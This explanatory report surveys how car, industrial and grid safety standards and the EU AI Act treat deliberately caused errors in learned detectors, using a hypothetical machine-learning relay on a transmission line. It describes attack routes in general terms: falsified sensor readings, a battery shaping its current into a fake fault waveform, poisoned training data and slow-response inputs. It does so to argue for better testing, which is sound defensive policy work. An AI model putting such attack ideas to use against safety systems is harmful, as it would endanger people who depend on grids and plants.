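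Merging the safety and security standards is probably unnecessary. Safety and security specialists can stay in separate teams if someone is responsible for the handover between them. ISO/SAE 21434 already requires companies to manage how cybersecurity work interacts with related processes, and it describes a "cybersecurity case", a structured argument that the security risks are not unreasonable. The safety team could cite that argument in its safety case for each dangerous output of a detector. For a missed stop sign, it would have to cite the security team's analysis of stickers placed on signs to fool the detector, and a missing analysis would be easy to notice. This would take much less work than writing a new standard, although it would not improve the security team's evidence.

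ISO can write such a link into the standards themselves when it revises ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, both of which it lists as due for revision. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) describes two companion documents being prepared for the cybersecurity standard. One covers assurance levels and attack feasibility, and the working group expected to publish it in early 2026. The other covers testing. If the feasibility guidance included attacks through a camera's view of the road, security teams would have a common basis for rating the feasibility of an attack that uses a sticker, and it would be harder for them to treat road signs as outside their responsibility.

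## How rules for power grids and industrial plants treat deliberately caused errors

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in cars, is adapted from IEC 61508, which is older and broader. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote IEC 61508 for any electrical or programmable system that carries out a safety function, and engineers base the design of shutdown systems in chemical plants on it. Grids and plants also have their own security rules, and a European Union law on AI will soon apply to some of their detectors.

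### A failure target for each safety function

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 estimate how often a danger would arise, then decide how often they could tolerate the resulting accident. Take a vessel whose pressure climbs dangerously once in 10 years. If the company will accept an explosion no more than once in 5,000 years, the share of these occasions on which the shutdown system may fail is

(1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 0.002

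or once in 500. The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The vessel therefore needs a SIL 2 shutdown system. (For safety functions needed more than once a year, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead.)

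The engineers then check whether the equipment is good enough. Suppose the shutdown valve jams once in 250 years on average, nobody notices a jam until the next test, and technicians test the valve every year. A jam lasts half a year on average, so the share of the time for which the valve is out of action is

(1 ÷ 250) × ½ = 0.002

This just meets the target, provided nothing else in the system fails. Testing every six months would halve the figure.

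The calculation works because valves jam at random times and a test reveals the jam. A learned detector doesn't wear out this way. If it misses a certain pattern of readings, it will still miss it after any number of annual tests, and a test will reveal the weakness only if it includes that pattern.

Even for ordinary software, IEC 61508 prescribes methods for specifying, writing and checking a program rather than relying on a failure rate. The methods become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Many of them depend on tracing code to requirements, which is impossible for a trained network. IEC (2010) recommends against "artificial intelligence" at SIL 2 and above, but that entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, so it does not clearly apply to a detector.

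A developer could try to measure the detector's miss rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.2% of dangers, the developer would have to test it on about 1,500 independent dangers without a miss. The vessel in the example would take 15,000 years to produce that many. The developer would therefore have to simulate nearly all of them, and the accuracy of the result would depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

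The standard also distinguishes dangerous failures, where a safety function would not act when needed, from safe failures, such as acting when it isn't needed. This distinction suits a pressure vessel, but on a heavily loaded grid a needless trip can be the dangerous failure, as happened with the relays in 2003.

### An attacker who causes the danger and hides it

The target of 0.002 rests on multiplying two rates. Dangerous pressure occurs 0.1 times a year and the shutdown system fails on 0.002 of those occasions, which gives

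0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002

explosions a year. This assumes that the pressure does not rise *because* the shutdown system has failed, or the other way round. An attacker who raises the pressure and falsifies the reading produces both events together. One successful attack in 1,000 years would add 0.001 explosions a year, five times the whole allowance, and a better valve would not reduce it.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable malevolent action when they look for hazards. If they find a security threat, the standard says they "should" analyse it, which makes the analysis a recommendation rather than a requirement. It leaves the details of security to other documents.

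A third edition is close to publication. Voting on the final draft of its general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, according to a standards catalogue entry for the IEC text, but the 2010 edition was still the published one at that point. Two of the changes could matter for learned detectors. The hardware part gains requirements on common-cause failures, according to the IEC entry, and these affect any design that relies on a second channel. The software part covers "data driven systems" in a separate annex from its guidance on configuration data. The 2010 edition used "data driven systems" to mean conventional programs that engineers adapt by filling in tables of data, so the new annex may not be about machine learning. IEC refers readers to a separate technical report, IEC TR 63069, for coordination between safety and security.

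### Where the AI sits in the safety function

In January 2024 ISO and IEC published a joint technical report, TR 5469, to help engineers with the cases that IEC 61508 fits badly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. It divides these uses further into levels, which look like this on a power grid:

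| Level | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, able to decide automatically | A learned relay that trips a line |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, without deciding automatically | A network that warns engineers of a drifting sensor in a relay |
| B1, B2 | In developing the system, with or without automatic decisions | A program that proposes relay settings |
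| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it | A controller that loads lines close to their limits, so that relays have to act more often |
| D | Outside it and isolated enough to have no effect | A maintenance planner on a separate network |

A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods that make up for the shortfall. For class III, nobody has identified methods that would reduce the risk enough. A small network with a few inputs might qualify for class II. It may belong to a different class once its developer considers attackers, because methods that control accidental errors, such as testing on more data, may do little against deliberate ones.

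The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses resilience to malicious inputs, including adversarial attacks on the model itself, but engineers do not have to follow it. The certification company Nemko, in a text also titled *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, describes the report as informative guidance and a foundation for a later specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Its proposed scope includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". This wording could prompt developers to think about attacks without requiring them to test a system against one. The final wording may be stronger. The series as a whole is not ready for use, because the part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

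### Industrial security: who can reach the controller

IEC 62443 is the main family of security standards for industrial control systems. Engineers divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them, and choose a security level for each zone. The levels are defined by the type of attacker they protect against. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 against people with specialist skills, extensive resources and strong motivation. Like the cybersecurity standard for cars, IEC 62443 does not require anyone to estimate how often attacks happen.

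Most of the requirements concern who can log in, what they may do, which zones can exchange data and whether anyone has altered a message on the way. These requirements would stop many attacks on a learned detector, because an attacker has to reach the data link to falsify readings on it.

The family goes beyond access in one requirement, which is that a control system validate the syntax and content of inputs that directly affect its actions. In principle, this covers false inputs to a model, but engineers usually meet such a requirement by rejecting malformed messages and impossible values. An ordinary validity check accepts a false pump temperature of 60 °C because the reading has the right format and a possible value. Most of the readings that defeated detectors in the water-plant studies were of this kind.

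A system must also be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. A deceived detector doesn't trigger this protection, because the plant seems to be operating normally.

The part of IEC 62443 on product development may be more useful. It requires a manufacturer to write a threat model and test its defences against the threats in it. The manufacturer therefore has to test against adversarial inputs if it lists them as a threat, but not if it lists only intruders and malware. It could easily leave out an attacker who packs ice around a temperature sensor, because that attack doesn't use the network.

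### The North American grid

Electric utilities in the United States must follow the reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the high-voltage grid, once the federal energy regulator approves them. NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A relay that can trip a major transmission line meets that definition, whether it follows a fixed rule or a learned one.

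The CIP standards require utilities to control physical and electronic access, apply security updates, track software changes, manage risks from suppliers and plan for recovery. At more important sites, utilities must also carry out regular vulnerability assessments, which examine the security controls around the equipment. A utility could pass an assessment even if one of its relays never detected short circuits with a certain waveform, because the assessment does not test how relays respond to waveforms.

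One CIP standard requires utilities to protect real-time data in transit between control centres, which makes the data harder to alter. But encryption does not help if an attacker changes a reading before it enters the protected link, because the false reading is then encrypted and delivered like any other.

According to a practitioner's post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against its use. They also contain nothing for or against learned detectors. One advantage of this is that a utility cannot avoid the access rules by replacing a conventional relay with a learned one. However, the standards also have no rule about false inputs to a model.

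NERC does regulate a relay's output in one respect. After the blackout of 2003, it adopted a standard on how much load a relay must tolerate without tripping. Under the usual criterion, the relay must stay closed at 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, with the voltage down to 85% of normal. For a line like Sammis-Star, which carries 2,190 amps at 199 kilovolts per phase, the impedance at that point is

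(0.85 × 199,000) ÷ (1.5 × 2,190) ≈ 51 ohms

The relay in the earlier invented example, set to trip below 70 ohms, would break the rule if it used the same limit at the angle between voltage and current that the standard specifies. An engineer can check a fixed setting with this one calculation. A learned relay has no such setting, so the utility would have to test many overloads and argue that the relay behaves similarly for those in between. Passing these tests would show that ordinary heavy loads do not cause a false trip, but someone might still be able to construct a waveform that does.

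### Advice from CISA and NIST

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to update their threat models regularly with attacks specific to AI, such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning. They also recommend regular "red teaming", in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses. That recommendation appears in a worked example about a program that predicts when equipment needs maintenance and has read-only access to plant data. The agencies do not set out a stricter programme for systems that actively control equipment, but it would seem odd to test a read-only program against attackers and exempt a detector that can trip a power line.

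They do recommend other protections for active systems, including safety thresholds, alternative sensors and a way to fall back on conventional automation. They want operators to test AI away from the live plant before using it there, and to connect real hardware in the later tests. They also warn that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing. The document states that it imposes no requirements.

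The 2025 classification by NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage: the correctness of the output, the availability of the system or the privacy of its data. It also lists six capabilities an attacker might have. For a learned relay, some of these would be:

- control of training data, for example by adding mislabelled faults to a shared library of waveforms
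- control of the model, through a corrupted software update
- control of the input, by falsifying current or voltage measurements
- the ability to query the model, by buying the same relay and experimenting on it

A developer might overlook one kind of availability attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack, where an input makes the model take longer to respond. If a relay has to act within two cycles of the current, a correct answer that arrives later is a missed detection. Networks that do the same amount of computation for every input should be largely immune, so a developer can deal with this attack by choosing one of them.

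The classification sets no legal requirements. According to the classification, widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in modern cryptography. A draft successor went out for comment on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions on a user's behalf. That focus is a reasonable priority for the field but probably adds little for a relay that classifies waveforms.

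NIST is also planning advice for critical infrastructure. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a profile, which adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to one area of use. They emphasise a "heightened need for adversarial robustness" at every stage of a system's life. Their examples of trustworthy AI include a plant monitoring system that developers have hardened against adversarial input and that someone checks for operation outside the conditions in which it has been verified. The note is a plan and a request for contributions, so it contains no test method or pass mark. The scope of a separate NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity includes power grids that use AI to balance loads, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

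### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is the only one of these rules that both names adversarial examples and has the force of law. Its strictest ordinary requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. For infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in any of the following:

- the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating
- the management and operation of road traffic
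- the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as large data centres

The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure can function without. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A learned relay fits this description well, because a line can carry power without one until something goes wrong. A program that only forecasts demand would normally fall outside it.

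The preamble also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. If a water company bought two nearly identical anomaly detectors, one to find failing pumps and prevent floods and the other to find intruders, only the first would be high-risk, even though an attacker has more reason to deceive the second.

In 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component, explaining in the amendment that the term should include only AI systems that could adversely affect the health and safety of people or property. The narrower definition should still cover a relay whose failure could leave a live conductor on the ground.

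The infrastructure list does not cover two other kinds of detector discussed in connection with accidents. A refinery like the one at Texas City does not supply electricity, water, gas or heating to the public, so a learned level gauge there would be high-risk only if it counted as a safety component of a product under certain EU product laws. A car's pedestrian detector is part of a vehicle, not of road-traffic management, so the EU regulates it through vehicle approval rules. Legislators are supposed to add the Act's requirements to those rules later.

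Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

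The obligation to test comes not from Article 15 but from Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems and to ensure through testing that they comply with the Act's requirements, including those of Article 15. If measures against adversarial examples are appropriate for a system, its provider must therefore test whether the system meets that part of Article 15. But Article 15 requires these measures only "where appropriate", so a manufacturer might argue that its relay needs no measures against false inputs because it sits in a locked substation on a protected network. For infrastructure systems, the manufacturer normally makes this assessment without an outside body, although the authorities can ask for its documentation afterwards.

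None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that would explain them in detail were late. The amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for safety components of critical infrastructure (Bayern Innovativ, *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*) and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

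Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Under the Commission's proposal, selling one unit before that date was enough to exempt later units of the same model. Relays often stay in service for decades, so a model launched in 2027 could be exempt from Article 15 for most of its time in use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add rules on high-risk AI safety components to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers machinery in industrial plants. The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, already requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, where appropriate to the risk. It does not mention adversarial examples, but a machine that someone can make unsafe by causing its detector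 to misclassify would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

### A learned detector that can trip a transmission line

A relay on a 345-kilovolt line could feed three voltages and three currents into a trained network and open the breaker if the network classifies them as a short circuit. A utility might want this because solar plants and batteries supply too little fault current for its older relay settings. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by IEEE PSRC, a committee of protection engineers, already lists neural networks as an emerging way to detect faults that draw too little current for ordinary relays to pick up.

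Two kinds of attacker might try to deceive the relay. One has broken into the substation's network and can alter measurements before they reach the relay. The other controls a large battery connected nearby and can shape its current to produce a waveform that looks like a fault. The relay would measure this waveform accurately, just as a camera accurately records a sticker on a road sign. The battery attack is hypothetical, and none of the experiments described earlier tested it.

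| Rule | Force | Test of the detector against deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU from 2 December 2027 | Required if measures against such attacks are appropriate |
| IEC 62443 | Usually by contract | Required only for threats in the manufacturer's own threat model |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Usually by contract | Advises a threat analysis, with no test of a model |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Voluntary | Discusses attacks and defences |
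| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Advises red teaming and threat models that include adversarial inputs |
| NIST's 2025 classification | Voluntary | Lists attacks to consider |
| NERC standards | Binding in the United States | No provision |

IEC 61508 may not apply to line protection. The IEC marks the standard as highly relevant to smart grids, but utilities do not normally assign safety integrity levels to line protection, and relays have their own product standards.

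A utility in Ohio could install the relay and comply with every NERC standard without ever testing whether the relay can be deceived. The access rules would make an attack much harder for the intruder in the substation, but they would not prevent one using the battery, whose owner has permission to send current to the grid and doesn't need to enter anyone else's network. The utility might follow CISA's advice and test the relay anyway. But it could not follow the agencies' preference for a human in the loop, because the relay has to act within 34 milliseconds.

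In Spain, Article 15 would apply to a new model first sold in 2028. The battery's owner may be entitled to supply power but is not entitled to control the relay, so the phrase "unauthorised third parties" seems broad enough to include the owner. Because the false waveform arrives along the power line, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that a locked door made measures against adversarial inputs unnecessary.

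Even then, the Act does not specify how rigorous the testing must be. Testers could add random noise to some recorded waveforms, find that the relay still works and write a favourable report. A useful test would let attackers study a copy of the relay and search for the worst waveforms that a battery of a stated size could produce, both to trip a healthy line and to conceal a short circuit. The attackers would have to succeed with real current in a test circuit, because a waveform that works in a file may no longer work after travelling along a line.
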